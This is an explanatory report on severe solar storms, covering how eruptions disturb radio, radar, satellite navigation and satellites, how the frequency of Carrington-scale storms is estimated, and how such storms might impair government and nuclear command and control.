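# Severe solar storms, the loss of command and control, and global catastrophic risk

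## Solar storms, command systems and the chain between them

A solar storm is a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field, upper atmosphere and surrounding space that follows an eruption on the Sun. Most do little harm. The strongest can block long-range radio, disrupt satellite navigation, damage satellites and drive stray currents through power grids, sometimes across much of the world and within a few days. Governments and armed forces rely on these systems to monitor threats, communicate and give orders. A severe storm might therefore stop leaders from governing in an emergency, or lead a nuclear-armed state to think that an enemy is disabling its sensors. Whether either could lead to a global catastrophe is an open question. No published study appears to model the whole path from the Sun to that outcome, though specialists have studied parts of it closely.

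### What an eruption sends towards Earth

Eruptions usually begin above sunspots, where the Sun's magnetic field is twisted and strained. The field suddenly shifts to a less strained arrangement and releases energy as light, fast particles and a cloud of matter, which travel at very different speeds.

The first part of a solar storm to reach Earth is the radiation from a solar flare, a sudden burst of light, X-rays and often radio waves. It takes about eight minutes to arrive, according to NASA, and no warning can arrive before it because no signal travels faster than light. Flares last from minutes to hours, according to NOAA's *Solar Flares (Radio Blackouts)*, a guide from the US agency that forecasts space weather. Their X-rays knock electrons loose in the lower part of the ionosphere, the electrically charged region of the upper atmosphere. High-frequency (HF) radio, at 3 to 30 MHz, covers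 long distances by bending back to the ground from higher layers, so its signals have to cross this lower, denser layer. There the extra electrons collide with the surrounding gas and absorb the signals, causing a radio blackout on the sunlit side of the planet.

Solar radio bursts can also affect HF radio, radar and satellite navigation. These radio waves from the Sun mask a signal with noise but do not weaken it. One common type of burst starts 10 to 20 minutes after the flare's peak and can last for hours, according to NOAA's *Subscription Services*, a guide to the agency's alerts.

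Solar energetic particles arrive next. They are mostly protons moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. NASA gives their usual travel time as 20 to 30 minutes, while NOAA cites about ten minutes for a very energetic proton and many hours for slower ones. Travel time depends heavily on how well the magnetic field between the Sun and Earth connects the eruption site to us. Earth's field steers the particles towards the poles, where they create another absorbing layer and cut off HF radio. They also pass into satellites and upset or damage the electronics. NOAA's *Solar Radiation Storm* gives the duration of these particle storms as hours to days.

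The slowest product is the coronal mass ejection (CME), a cloud of magnetised plasma that can weigh billions of tons. It usually reaches Earth in one to four days, though the fastest take 15 to 18 hours, according to NOAA's *Coronal Mass Ejections*. When it hits Earth's magnetic field, it can set off a geomagnetic storm, sometimes at once. On 19 January 2026, NOAA recorded severe storm levels as a CME's shock front reached Earth. Such storms last from a few hours to several days, and the National Weather Service says the strongest can last up to a week.

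A CME gives more notice than a flare, but a government can know for two days that a storm is coming and learn only in the last hour whether it will be severe. Forecasters can see the cloud leave the Sun, but how hard it will hit depends largely on the direction of the magnetic field inside it. A field that points south disturbs Earth's field far more than one that points north. Forecasters can measure that direction only when the cloud reaches a monitoring satellite on the sunward side of Earth, which NOAA says gives 15 to 60 minutes of warning. *Understanding space weather to shield society* (Schrijver, Kauristie and colleagues, 2015), an international research plan, made it a priority to forecast the field more than 12 hours ahead.

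In real storms, the stages of this sequence can overlap. *GIC--Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) reports that NASA observed eight flares of the strongest class and at least seven CMEs between 7 and 11 May 2024. When eruptions are this close together, particles and light from one can arrive while the cloud from an earlier one is still passing. Disruption can also begin before the CME arrives. In May 1967 the opening burst of radio noise and X-rays was enough to disturb military control and communication, according to *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016).

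### How scientists measure a storm, and how often one comes

The usual measure of a geomagnetic storm's strength is the disturbance storm time index, or Dst. During a storm, a ring of electric current high above the equator grows stronger, and its magnetic field opposes Earth's own. This weakens the field at the ground, so Dst goes negative, and a deeper minimum means a stronger storm. The International Service of Geomagnetic Indices' *Dst index* explains that the index is based on hourly readings from four low-latitude observatories, in nanotesla (nT), and that the record starts in 1957. For scale, Earth's undisturbed field at the equator is roughly 30,000 nT.

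The US Geological Survey's *Space Weather Events of September 16, 2024* (2024) lists −422 nT for the storm of May 2024, −589 nT for March 1989, when Québec lost power, and about −900 nT for the 1859 storm that disrupted telegraphs. *GIC--Related Observations* gives −406 nT for May 2024. Different centres compute their own versions of the index, and a difference of 16 nT does not affect the argument.

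A more serious limitation is that Dst tracks one global current hourly, while the currents that threaten a power grid depend on fast, local changes in the magnetic field. In May 2024, the extreme ground disturbances in the American sector occurred within a 40-minute period. Dst also contains no information about radio bursts or energetic particles.

For the public, NOAA rates storms on three scales from 1 to 5, which it introduced in 1999 on the model of hurricane categories. Bill Murtagh of its forecasting centre, interviewed for *'A lot has changed'*, matched each scale to one product of an eruption: R to the flare, S to the particles and G to the CME. The top level of each, as NOAA describes it, looks like this:

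| Scale | Level 5 begins at | Average frequency per 11-year solar cycle | Possible effects at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, radio blackout | An X20 flare, twenty times the threshold of the strongest class | Less than 1 | No HF radio on the whole sunlit side for a number of hours |
| S, solar radiation storm | 100,000 protons of at least 10 MeV per second through each square centimetre, per unit of solid angle | Less than 1 | No HF radio through polar regions; some satellites useless |
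| G, geomagnetic storm | Kp = 9, the top of a global index of magnetic disturbance | 4 | Some grids collapse; HF radio impossible in many areas for one to two days; satellite navigation degraded for days |

The G scale doesn't distinguish among the most severe storms because Kp stops at 9. The storms of 2024 and 1859 get the same label, although their Dst values differ by a factor of two. G5 storms average four per solar cycle, but none occurred between October 2003 and May 2024. None of the scales rates radio bursts, since the R scale depends only on X-rays. IDA, a research institute that reviewed the scales for NOAA, found that users also wanted forecasts with more geographic detail.

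Planners therefore prefer to speak of return periods. The return period is the average interval between events of at least a given size. A 100-year storm has about a 1% chance of happening in any one year, which leaves a 99% chance that it does not. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.904. The chance of at least one in the decade is the remainder:

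1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or nearly 10%.

The calculation treats all years as alike and independent, but storms cluster around the peak of the solar cycle. This clustering matters a good deal for a forecast of next year and much less for a ten-year forecast, which covers most of a cycle.

A storm's return period also depends on which measure of the storm is used. *GIC--Related Observations* cites a 2025 analysis in which Elvidge and Themens rated the May 2024 storm a 1-in-12.5-year event by magnitude but a 1-in-41-year event by duration. Duration may matter more than magnitude for a transformer that heats up or a backup generator that burns fuel.

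### What it means to command

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) quotes the US military's definition of command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". In practice, this involves four functions: sensing what is happening, communicating it to whoever is responsible, deciding what to do, and having others execute the decision. These functions apply to a ministry as well as an army. A solar storm mostly disrupts sensing and communicating, which in turn impairs deciding and executing.

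Civil governments need wide communications more than fast ones. In a long blackout, ministers want reports on power, water, hospitals and fuel from many places, and they need a way to reach their agencies and the public. They can usually tolerate a delay of some hours. Much of the work, such as firefighting, also goes ahead without waiting for their decisions.

Conventional forces need faster and more precise information, but they can also cope with losing contact with senior leaders if commanders have planned for it. The Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* that operational commanders often decide tactical timing, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* makes distributing authority to subordinates part of its doctrine. The weak point is that officers have been trained to suspect an enemy first when they lose satellites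 and radio in a crisis. According to the *Defense Primer*, both China and Russia have developed strategies to disrupt American command systems.

Nuclear forces cannot delegate in this way without giving up the control that makes them tolerable. In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* sets two conflicting requirements: the system must carry an authorised order under all conditions, and it must prevent any accidental or unauthorised use. That order may also be to stop. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, aircraft and command posts that do this work. It has airborne backups in case headquarters are destroyed, and its designers protect critical equipment against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

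Missile warning also differs in that it leaves only minutes for a decision, so a false picture can do harm before anyone corrects it. The Department of Defense's main safeguard is to look for two independent sources "using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites, a practice known as dual phenomenology. If noise from the Sun gives a radar a false picture, the satellites should not confirm it.

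### When a disaster counts as a global catastrophe

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic describe a global catastrophic risk as one that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale". There is no agreed threshold, but they consider 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses clearly enough to qualify. In 2016, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set a much higher threshold of one tenth of humanity dying, or more than 800 million people today.

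Existing estimates of direct storm damage fall short of both thresholds. A study by Lloyd's of London and the firm AER estimated that a repeat of the 1859 storm would cost the United States 0.6 to 2.6 trillion dollars (cited in Facskó, Koban and colleagues, 2023, *Space Weather Effects on Critical Infrastructure*). Rivers (2024), in *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms*, modelled a far rarer 1-in-10,000-year storm and found that overheated transformers would leave about 1% of people in Europe and North America without electricity for months to years. That is somewhat more than ten million people, and nearly all of them would have to die for the toll to reach even the lower threshold. The result assumes that utilities hold spares for a third of their large transformers, and it covers only one way a grid can fail. Still, a disaster on this scale would be terrible but regional,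 and most of the world would be able to help. It would become a global catastrophe only if something multiplied the damage, and a failure of command is one candidate.

### The chain and its two routes

The path from the Sun to mass harm has five links, and each rests on its own kind of evidence.

1. Eruption. The Sun produces an unusually strong flare, particle burst or CME, and Earth lies in the way. Statistics of past storms bear on this link.
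2. Physical disturbance. The ionosphere, the radiation around satellites and the magnetic field at the ground all change, and the changing field drives geomagnetically induced currents through power lines. Physics and direct measurement cover this well.
3. Loss of a service. Radio, radar, navigation, satellites or electric power fail or degrade. The evidence consists of engineering models and records of past failures. In 2015 Schrijver and colleagues still listed the measurement of society's vulnerability as work to be done.
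4. Loss or corruption of command. Leaders cannot see or give orders, or they act on a false picture. Published descriptions of command systems, historical cases and exercises help here, but states keep much of the detail secret.
5. Mass harm. War, or a collapse of essential supplies that nobody manages to halt, kills people on a global scale. No solar storm has ever led to this, so expert argument has to do most of the work.

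Writers on the subject often skip links in this chain. In a single paragraph, Facskó and colleagues go from a storm like that of 1859 to a civilisation "thrown back to the 19th century for months", with every lift, computer and air conditioner useless. They offer no model of the steps between. Induced currents build up in long conductors such as transmission lines. A lift stops if the grid stops, but that step belongs to the third link and has to be shown there.

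In principle, the probability of the whole chain is the chance of the eruption, times the chance of the disturbance given the eruption, and so on for each later step. If any step is unlikely, so is the whole chain, however likely the other steps are. But the failure rates of a radio, a satellite and a radar should not be multiplied as if the failures were independent, because one storm can hit all three within the same hours.

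The chain splits at the fourth link. Leaders may lose the ability to command, or they may keep it and use it in the mistaken belief that they are under attack. The two outcomes would probably result from different kinds of storm, though this is an inference from the timings above, not a finding. Losing the ability to command becomes dangerous when services stay down long enough to exhaust batteries, fuel and spare equipment, so the likely cause is a geomagnetic storm that disables the power grid. A mistaken attack warning could come from a flare and a radio burst that arrive unannounced, last an hour and damage nothing. This route would also require an adversary whom the leaders already half expect to strike.

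The routes can also combine. To correct a false alarm, a forecaster who knows that the Sun caused it has to reach the person deciding how to respond, but the storm may have taken down the links between them.

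## How large solar storms get and how often they come

The modern network of magnetic observatories has never recorded a storm as strong as the one in 1859. The strongest it has recorded, in March 1989, reached about two thirds of the usual Dst figure for 1859. Hudson notes in *Solar extreme events* that the direct record for most measures of solar activity covers no more than a century and a half. To estimate how often a storm like the one in 1859 occurs, researchers have to extrapolate beyond their data. They can also look for traces of older eruptions in tree rings and ice cores, and for larger flares on other stars.

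### Fitting a curve to a short record

From here on, a storm's strength means its lowest Dst with the minus sign dropped. To estimate how often extreme storms occur, researchers calculate how often past storms exceeded each strength, fit a curve to those rates, and extend it to storms stronger than any in the data. Several curves can fit the ordinary storms about equally well but give very different rates for the rare ones.

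A power law has the form N(≥x) = C·x⁻ᵏ, where N is the yearly number of storms of strength x or more, and C and k are estimated from the data. Doubling x divides the rate by 2ᵏ, however large x is. Under a lognormal curve, the logarithm of storm strength follows a bell curve, and far out in the tail each further doubling of strength cuts the rate by a larger factor than the last. Extreme-value methods focus on the largest storms and estimate how quickly the tail falls without assuming either shape in advance, but this leaves few storms to base the estimate on.

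Physics gives some support to both the power law and the lognormal curve. Flare sizes roughly follow a power law, which Aschwanden (2025), in *New Trends in Astrophysical Self-Organized Criticality*, relates to avalanches: stress builds up until something slips, and the slip can stop at once or spread. The review also gives reasons for departures from the law, including the limited size of sunspot regions, which restricts how large flares can get. A geomagnetic storm also depends on much that happens after the eruption. If its strength is the product of many varying factors, we would expect a lognormal curve.

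The best-known estimate comes from Riley's *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012). Riley fitted power laws to flare intensities, CME speeds, Dst, and proton counts inferred from nitrate in ice, and put the chance of a storm above 850 nT in the next decade at about 12%. If storms arrive independently at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). A 12% chance in ten years therefore means λ ≈ 0.0128, or one such storm every 78 years on average.

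Riley (2014), in slides also titled *On the Probability of Occurrence of Extreme Space Weather Events*, lists the assumptions behind this kind of fit: a roughly steady rate, independent storms and a power law. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, criticised the power-law assumption because a power law has a fat tail and so makes giant storms relatively common. Later work also undermined the nitrate data by showing that nitrate peaks in ice reflect events such as forest fires. The 12% figure is based on Dst, so the nitrate problem does not affect it.

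In *On the lognormality of historical magnetic storm intensity statistics* (2015), Love and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted storm maxima from 1957 to 2012 better than a power law did. Their estimated rate for storms above 850 nT was still almost the same as Riley's, at 1.13 per century (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.41), so a curve with a thinner tail does not necessarily give a lower estimate.

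Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, fitted both a power law and a lognormal curve to the storm data. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means refitting each curve to many random resamplings of the storm list and measuring how much the result varies. The power law gave a 10.3% chance per decade of a storm like the one in 1859, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 18.7%. The lognormal curve gave 3.0%, with an interval from 0.6% to 9.0%. Nearly all of the lognormal interval lies inside the power-law interval, so a few decades of data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

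### How strong was the storm of 1859?

All of these estimates assume a particular strength for the 1859 storm, but that strength is uncertain. Automatic recorders at some observatories could not follow the large, rapid swings in the magnetic field, so researchers rely mostly on readings from the Colaba observatory in Bombay. Staff there read the instruments by eye, every hour in quiet conditions and as often as every five minutes during the storm.

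Early estimates of the 1859 storm's strength were very high. *The extreme magnetic storm of 1–2 September 1859* (Tsurutani et al., 2003) put it at about 1,760 nT, based on the likely speed and magnetic field of the CME, and found this consistent with a drop of 1,600 nT at Colaba. But that drop was a single reading at one place, whereas Dst averages an hour of readings from four observatories. Later estimates were lower by nearly half. *The 1859 space weather event revisited* (Cliver and Dietrich, 2013) gave 900 nT, with a range from 850 to 1,050.

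Love and colleagues (2024) examine the uncertainty most fully in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*. They compared the global index with hourly averages from individual low-latitude observatories during 18 intense storms between 1957 and 2015, which showed how far one station's readings can differ from the index. The worst hour of the 1859 storm at Colaba fell near local noon, so their best estimate uses only modern readings from around noon, when a single station tracks the index more closely.

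The answer depends on one entry in the Colaba yearbook. At 06:20 universal time on 2 September, the observers recorded a drop of 1,821 nT, adjusted for latitude. Seven minutes later it was 1,386 nT. A reading due at about 06:07 is missing, and Love and colleagues wonder whether the staff were struggling to take accurate measurements. In their model, only about one in a million storms of this strength would produce such a large reading at such a station. Either electric currents high above the day side of Earth added to the local disturbance, or the reading is wrong.

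The most likely strength is 964 nT with the reading included (68% interval 855 to 1,087 nT) and 866 nT without it (768 to 977 nT). The 11% difference in strength corresponds to a more than twofold difference in frequency. Using Love's 2021 extreme-value fit to storms from 1902 to 2019, Love and colleagues found a typical wait of 1,003 years for the stronger storm and 445 years for the weaker one.

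The table shows the estimates on the same scale. The ten-year chances for the 2015 and 2024 studies are calculated from their published rates using the formula above.

| Study | Curve | Storm of at least | Chance in ten years | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley (2012) | Power law | 850 nT | 12% | – |
| Love and colleagues, 2015 | Lognormal | 850 nT | 11% | 4–21% (95%) |
| Riley and Love | Power law | 1859 level | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% (95%) |
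| Riley and Love | Lognormal | 1859 level | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% (95%) |
| Love and colleagues, 2024, doubtful reading kept | Extreme-value | 964 nT | 1.0% | 0.4–2.4% (68%) |
| Love and colleagues, 2024, doubtful reading dropped | Extreme-value | 866 nT | 2.2% | 0.9–4.9% (68%) |

The ranges in the last two rows reflect only uncertainty about the strength of the 1859 storm. Uncertainty in the curve would widen them. Differences in how the storm is defined explain only part of the spread between estimates, because the estimates for nearly identical thresholds of 850 and 866 nT still differ by a factor of five. The rest comes from differences in the curve, the fitting method and the years of data.

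Counting the large storms since 1859 gives a rough check on these estimates. Cliver and Dietrich put the storm of May 1921 at 825 to 900 nT, so there may have been two storms of roughly this size in that time, or about one every 80 years, which agrees with the higher estimates. But with only two events, the true average interval could be anywhere from a few decades to several centuries, and a count that starts with a famous storm tends to overstate how often such storms come. The evidence supports little more precision than a chance of between 1% and 12% per decade.

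Love and colleagues point out that a lower estimate of the 1859 storm's intensity is more worrying, because the storm disrupted telegraphs around the world whatever its Dst was. If 866 nT was enough to cause that disruption, storms capable of it come more often than if it took 964 nT.

### Older eruptions in tree rings and ice

Evidence for much larger events comes from solar energetic particles. When fast protons hit the atmosphere, they produce rare radioactive atoms. Trees take up carbon-14 from the air, and beryllium-10 and chlorine-36 settle onto polar ice. A sharp rise in these atoms in a securely dated tree ring or ice layer can therefore reveal a burst of particles that occurred long before anyone had instruments. Chlorine-36 responds best to protons of about 60 MeV, while carbon-14 and beryllium-10 respond best to protons of around 235 MeV, so researchers can compare them to estimate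 the mix of energies as well as the size of the burst.

Two bursts stand out in the historical era, in AD 774–775 and AD 993–994. *36Cl concentrations from polar ice cores set new constraints on the Carrington event* (Mekhaldi, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) also lists bursts around 660 BC, 5259 BC and 7176 BC, and others during the last ice age. Its figures imply that the burst of 774 delivered about thirty times as many protons above 30 MeV as that of August 1972, the largest of the space age by this measure. A single ice core would probably miss any burst below about ten times the 1972 level, so the ancient record includes only very large ones.

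The same method shows no extreme particle event in 1859, although that year's geomagnetic storm was one of the strongest on record. Mekhaldi and colleagues measured chlorine-36 in two ice cores from Greenland and one from Antarctica and found no significant rise. Any particle burst that year was at most about three times as large as that of 1972, and there may have been none at Earth.

Large geomagnetic storms often occur without a strong particle event. Mekhaldi and colleagues found that only ten of the 31 largest storms since 1957 came within five days of a particle event strong enough to be detected at ground level. Much of the mismatch arises because the two tend to come from different parts of the Sun. Particles follow the Sun's magnetic field, which curves so that Earth connects best to the Sun's western edge, while the CMEs that hit Earth squarely tend to leave from near the centre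 of the disk.

Flares are an equally poor guide to the storm that follows. In *First observations of a geomagnetic superstorm with a sub-L1 monitor*, Weiler, Möstl and colleagues (2024) traced the storm of May 2024 to five CMEs. The strongest associated flare was an X2.2, about a ninth of the threshold for NOAA's top radio-blackout category. Together, those moderate eruptions caused the strongest geomagnetic storm in two decades. Conversely, a large flare or particle event need not bring an equally large geomagnetic storm.

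So the burst of 774 does not show that a geomagnetic storm thirty times as strong as a modern one is possible, and its rarity is weak evidence of how often a storm that could black out a grid occurs. The burst is more relevant to the risks to satellites and polar radio. The estimates in the table cover only geomagnetic storms, so they do not give the odds of a flare or radio burst that might set off a false alarm.

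### Superflares on Sun-like stars

Astronomers can also estimate how often flares occur by observing many stars for a short time instead of one star for a long time. In *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (2024), Vasilyev and colleagues searched Kepler space telescope data on 56,450 stars similar to the Sun in temperature and in how much their brightness varies. They found 2,889 superflares on 2,527 of the stars. Most released more than 10³⁴ erg, over ten times the energy of the largest flares observed on the Sun. The observations add up to about 220,000 years of stellar activity, which gives an average of one superflare per star every 76 years.

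The rate of one superflare per century is an average over many stars and may not apply to the Sun, which could belong to a quieter group that Kepler observations cannot distinguish from the rest. However, the stellar rates line up with an extension of the Sun's flare distribution to higher energies, which supports applying the average to the Sun. The absence of a superflare in the past 150 years is only weak evidence against doing so, because at one per century a gap that long would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

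Tree rings and ice cores give further reason to doubt that the Sun produces a superflare every century. At that rate it would have produced about 90 since 7176 BC, while Mekhaldi and colleagues list five extreme particle bursts over that time. More may be found in years that nobody has yet measured closely. Still, the gap suggests either that the Sun flares less than the average star in the survey or that most superflares do not send an extreme burst of particles to Earth. The survey provides no direct evidence about geomagnetic storms, because Kepler recorded light and not the magnetic clouds that cause them.

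### Whether Earth's magnetic response has a ceiling

In *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms* (*Nature*, July 2026), Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues argue that an apparent limit on how strongly Earth responds to the solar wind, the stream of plasma from the Sun, is an artefact of uncertain measurement. Decades of observations had suggested such a limit. The disturbance near Earth rose in proportion to the solar wind when the wind was weak or moderate, but seemed to level off when it was very strong. Researchers called this saturation and proposed ten physical explanations without agreeing on one.

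The strength of the driving, in their analysis, is an electric field:

E = v·B·sin²(θ/2)

Here v is the speed of the solar wind, B is the strength of its magnetic field perpendicular to the Sun–Earth line, and θ is the angle of that field from north. A wind of 800 km/s carrying a field of 30 nT that points due south gives 24 millivolts per metre (mV/m), which is extreme. The polar cap index, calculated from ground magnetometers near both poles, measures the response.

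Measurements of solar wind driving are imprecise because the monitoring spacecraft sits about 1.5 million kilometres sunward of Earth. The wind can change on the way, a different part of it may strike Earth, and its arrival time is uncertain by minutes. Sivadas and colleagues compared the spacecraft's readings with those of satellites close to Earth and found random errors of at least 30%.

Random errors usually cancel in an average, but they don't here because very strong winds are rare. Suppose that 100 winds have a true strength of 10 and five have a true strength of 20, and that one in ten of the weaker winds is misread as 20. Fifteen winds now have a reading of 20, but their true average is only 13.3. If Earth's response is proportional to the true strength, its average response to those 15 winds will match a strength of 13.3. A graph of response against reading will therefore bend over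 even though the physical response has not levelled off. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which the true value behind an extreme reading is probably less extreme.

To test whether the effect was large enough to explain the bend, Sivadas and colleagues simulated a response with no ceiling and added errors in timing and strength like those they had measured. The simulation produced nearly the same bend as 25 years of observations. They then corrected the real data by replacing each reading with the average true strength the model assigns to it. After this correction, the polar cap index and a separate index of electric currents in the auroral zone both rose in a straight line with the driving up to 15 mV/m. The second index matters because the polar cap index was originally scaled to match the solar wind.

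There is too little data above 15 mV/m to tell whether the straight line continues. The main claim, that extreme disturbances could be twice as strong as previously thought, comes from extending that line to about 25 mV/m. In a 2022 preprint, *Uncertainty in solar wind forcing explains polar cap potential saturation*, the group had put the effect at about 300% larger, so the size of the correction evidently depends a good deal on the details of the error model.

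One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees raised a harder objection in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). The solar wind changes physically as it passes through a shock wave in front of Earth, and the model might be counting some of that change as random error. According to the paper, the relevant electric field stays nearly the same across the shock on average, and the final version includes tests with different error sizes. The referee accepted most of this but maintained that the team had shown only that measurement error can explain the apparent ceiling, not that it explains all of it. In *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (Physics Today, 2026), Sarah Vines, a space scientist outside the team, says that the older physical models may still contain something relevant.

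The result also calls for caution because the simulation takes its range of true wind strengths from the polar cap index. If the response really did level off, that index would understate the strongest winds, and the correction would be biased towards a straight line. Sivadas and colleagues defend the choice by showing that the simulated readings closely match the real ones. On balance, they have removed the main evidence for a ceiling below 15 mV/m, but what happens in more extreme storms is still an open question. NASA likewise speaks of "possibly no limit" and calls for more observations of strong solar wind.

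None of this changes the frequency estimates in the table. Those fits use disturbances that magnetometers recorded on the ground, and the correction changes only the estimated strength of the solar wind behind a storm. The Colaba readings of 1859 are unaffected for the same reason. The correction could affect the estimates indirectly, because a physical ceiling would have been a reason to expect fewer giant storms than a fitted curve predicts, and that reason is now much weaker. But even this indirect effect is uncertain, because the study tested polar and auroral currents, not Dst.

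The result matters for scenarios that start with an assumed solar wind and calculate the disturbance on the ground. If the calculation includes a ceiling inferred from the uncorrected data, it could understate the disturbance by up to half. In the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought*, co-author Doğacan Öztürk connects the finding more broadly to the 100-year scenarios that industries use to set safety thresholds. Her concern applies only to scenarios built from solar-wind inputs, because a 100-year level taken directly from ground records, as in some studies of power grids, already includes Earth's actual response.

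A response twice as strong also does not mean twice the risk. If the most extreme readings overstate the wind that reaches Earth, then winds of that true strength are rarer than the readings suggest, which partly offsets the stronger response. Forecasters who rely on the distant spacecraft may not need to double their warnings either, because they have only its uncertain readings, and the old curve, including its bend, still describes the average response that has followed such readings.

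## How a storm disrupts radio, radar, satellites and data cables

Radio and radar are affected first and can fail a day or more before a CME reaches Earth and a geomagnetic storm begins. These failures usually end when the disturbance does and leave the equipment intact. Damage to satellites can be permanent. Researchers disagree about whether a storm could destroy the undersea cables that carry most data between continents.

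### Radio noise and the radar that faces the Sun

A flare drives fast electrons through the Sun's outer atmosphere, where they give off radio waves. The burst can range from tens of megahertz to several gigahertz, which includes the frequencies used by aircraft radio, mobile phones, satellite navigation and most radar. At a single frequency, a very strong burst can be thousands of times brighter than the quiet Sun. Bursts affect only the sunlit side of Earth and often fade within minutes, though some types last for hours.

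A solar radio burst can drown out a signal by raising the noise in a receiver. Navigation signals are especially vulnerable because the satellites broadcast at modest power from about 20,000 km up. Navigation receivers also have to pick up signals from most of the sky, which includes the Sun by day. A strong enough burst at the frequencies these satellites use, about 1.2 to 1.6 GHz, can make receivers across the daylit hemisphere lose their position at the same time.

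A radar listens through a narrow beam, so the Sun matters mainly when the beam points towards it. For a radar that scans low over the horizon for missiles, this can happen soon after sunrise or shortly before sunset. The outgoing pulse weakens with the square of the distance, and the echo weakens in the same way on its return. The power P that comes back from a target at range R therefore follows

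P ∝ 1/R⁴

The radar's maximum range for detecting a given target is proportional to N^(−1/4), where N is the noise. A hundredfold rise in noise cuts the range to about 32% of normal, and a ten-thousandfold rise cuts it to 10%.

Deliberate jamming works in the same way. A jammer broadcasts noise on the radar's frequency, and the operator loses the echoes from that direction. A solar burst can look much the same on the display, as one did on American missile-warning radars in May 1967. The best way to tell them apart is by direction, which is a simple check if the crew thinks to consider the Sun. Solar noise follows the Sun across the sky, and radars thousands of kilometres apart will all detect it in the Sun's direction. Bearings on a jamming aircraft would cross at a point near Earth.

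### Losing HF radio by day and at the poles

X-rays from a flare thicken the absorbing layer of the ionosphere, roughly 60 to 90 km up, and this weakens low-frequency radio signals the most. The loss in decibels is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. A path that loses 40 decibels at 5 MHz, leaving a ten-thousandth of the power, would lose about 10 decibels at 10 MHz, leaving a tenth.

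Radio operators can therefore often get through by moving to a higher frequency. They can't go too high, because the upper ionosphere bends signals back to the ground only up to a certain frequency, and higher ones escape into space. During a strong flare, absorption can extend past that limit, leaving no usable frequency. The effect is greatest where the Sun is overhead and absent at night. It ends soon after the flare does, because free electrons recombine quickly in the relatively dense air of the absorbing layer. Lee (2026), in *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm Gave a Transatlantic Flight a 43% Radiation Boost*, mentions two strong flares in early November 2025 that wiped out radio signals in South America. Satellite links use much higher frequencies, which pass through the absorbing layer almost unaffected.

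Solar protons cause radio blackouts in the polar regions by night as well as by day, and the blackouts last as long as the protons keep arriving. Aircraft on polar routes and ships in the Arctic have fewer alternatives than users elsewhere. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km above the equator, is below the horizon beyond about 81 degrees of latitude and low in the sky at latitudes well short of that. Satellites in polar orbits can serve these users if they have the right equipment.

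### Navigation errors and flickering signals

A third kind of disruption starts when a CME reaches Earth and sets off a geomagnetic storm. Electric currents and heating raise the electron density of the upper ionosphere in some regions and lower it in others. Where it falls, HF signals that would normally bend back to the ground pass through into space. Higher frequencies escape even more easily, so operators have to use lower ones, which are absorbed more strongly. These conditions can last a day or two.

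Satellite navigation suffers because a receiver works out its position from the travel time of signals, and free electrons delay them. The error in the apparent distance to a satellite, in metres, is

Δ = 40.3 × TEC / f²

where f is the frequency in hertz and TEC, the total electron content, is the number of free electrons in a column one square metre across between satellite and receiver. At the main GPS frequency of 1.575 GHz, an extra 10¹⁸ electrons in the column add about 16 metres. Simple receivers correct for a typical ionosphere, which a storm no longer resembles. Better ones compare two frequencies, which the electrons delay by different amounts, and can remove most of the error.

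Using two frequencies doesn't help much against scintillation, the radio equivalent of a star's twinkling. Small, uneven patches of plasma scatter a signal, so several copies of it reach the receiver by slightly different paths. As the patches drift, the copies alternately reinforce and cancel one another. The signal's strength and timing then fluctuate several times a second or faster, and the receiver may lose track of the satellite. Scintillation is most common near the magnetic equator after sunset and at high latitudes during storms. It mostly affects frequencies from about 100 MHz to a few gigahertz, so it can also disrupt some satellite communications. A storm can cause it repeatedly over several days, but each interruption may be short and confined to part of the sky.

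### Charged particles inside satellites

Storms can also physically damage satellites. In a process called surface charging, which can begin within minutes, electrons of moderate energy collect on a satellite's outer surfaces. Sunlit and shaded parts charge to different voltages, and a spark between them can disrupt or burn out a circuit.

Internal charging takes longer. Higher-energy electrons pass through a satellite's outer skin and lodge in cable insulation and circuit boards, where charge builds up over hours or days until it discharges close to sensitive electronics. The storm can leave Earth's outer radiation belt full of these electrons well after the magnetic disturbance subsides, so an operator may lose a satellite several days after conditions seem to start recovering. Navigation and geostationary satellites are the most exposed because their orbits pass through the outer belt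 or lie near its edge.

A single proton or heavier nucleus can cause a single-event upset by leaving a trail of charge in a chip that flips a stored bit. Error-correcting memory can repair many of these faults, and a restart clears most others, but a particle occasionally triggers a short circuit that destroys the chip. Solar particle storms make such hits far more frequent, though upsets also happen without them. Lee reports that Airbus pulled about 6,000 A320-family aircraft for a software fix after a malfunction on a commercial flight on 30 October 2025, a day with no solar storm. Lee attributes the fault to a stray cosmic ray.

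Measurements from the following month show how much radiation exposure varies with place and altitude. A flare on 11 November 2025 produced the largest particle event detectable at ground level in almost 20 years. British and Dutch researchers launched weather balloons and collected data from instruments on airliners. According to Lee, a flight from London to New York received 43% more radiation than usual. Balloons from Lerwick in Scotland measured levels above the "severe" aviation threshold at the altitudes where supersonic aircraft fly, but the International Civil Aviation Organization issued no warning.

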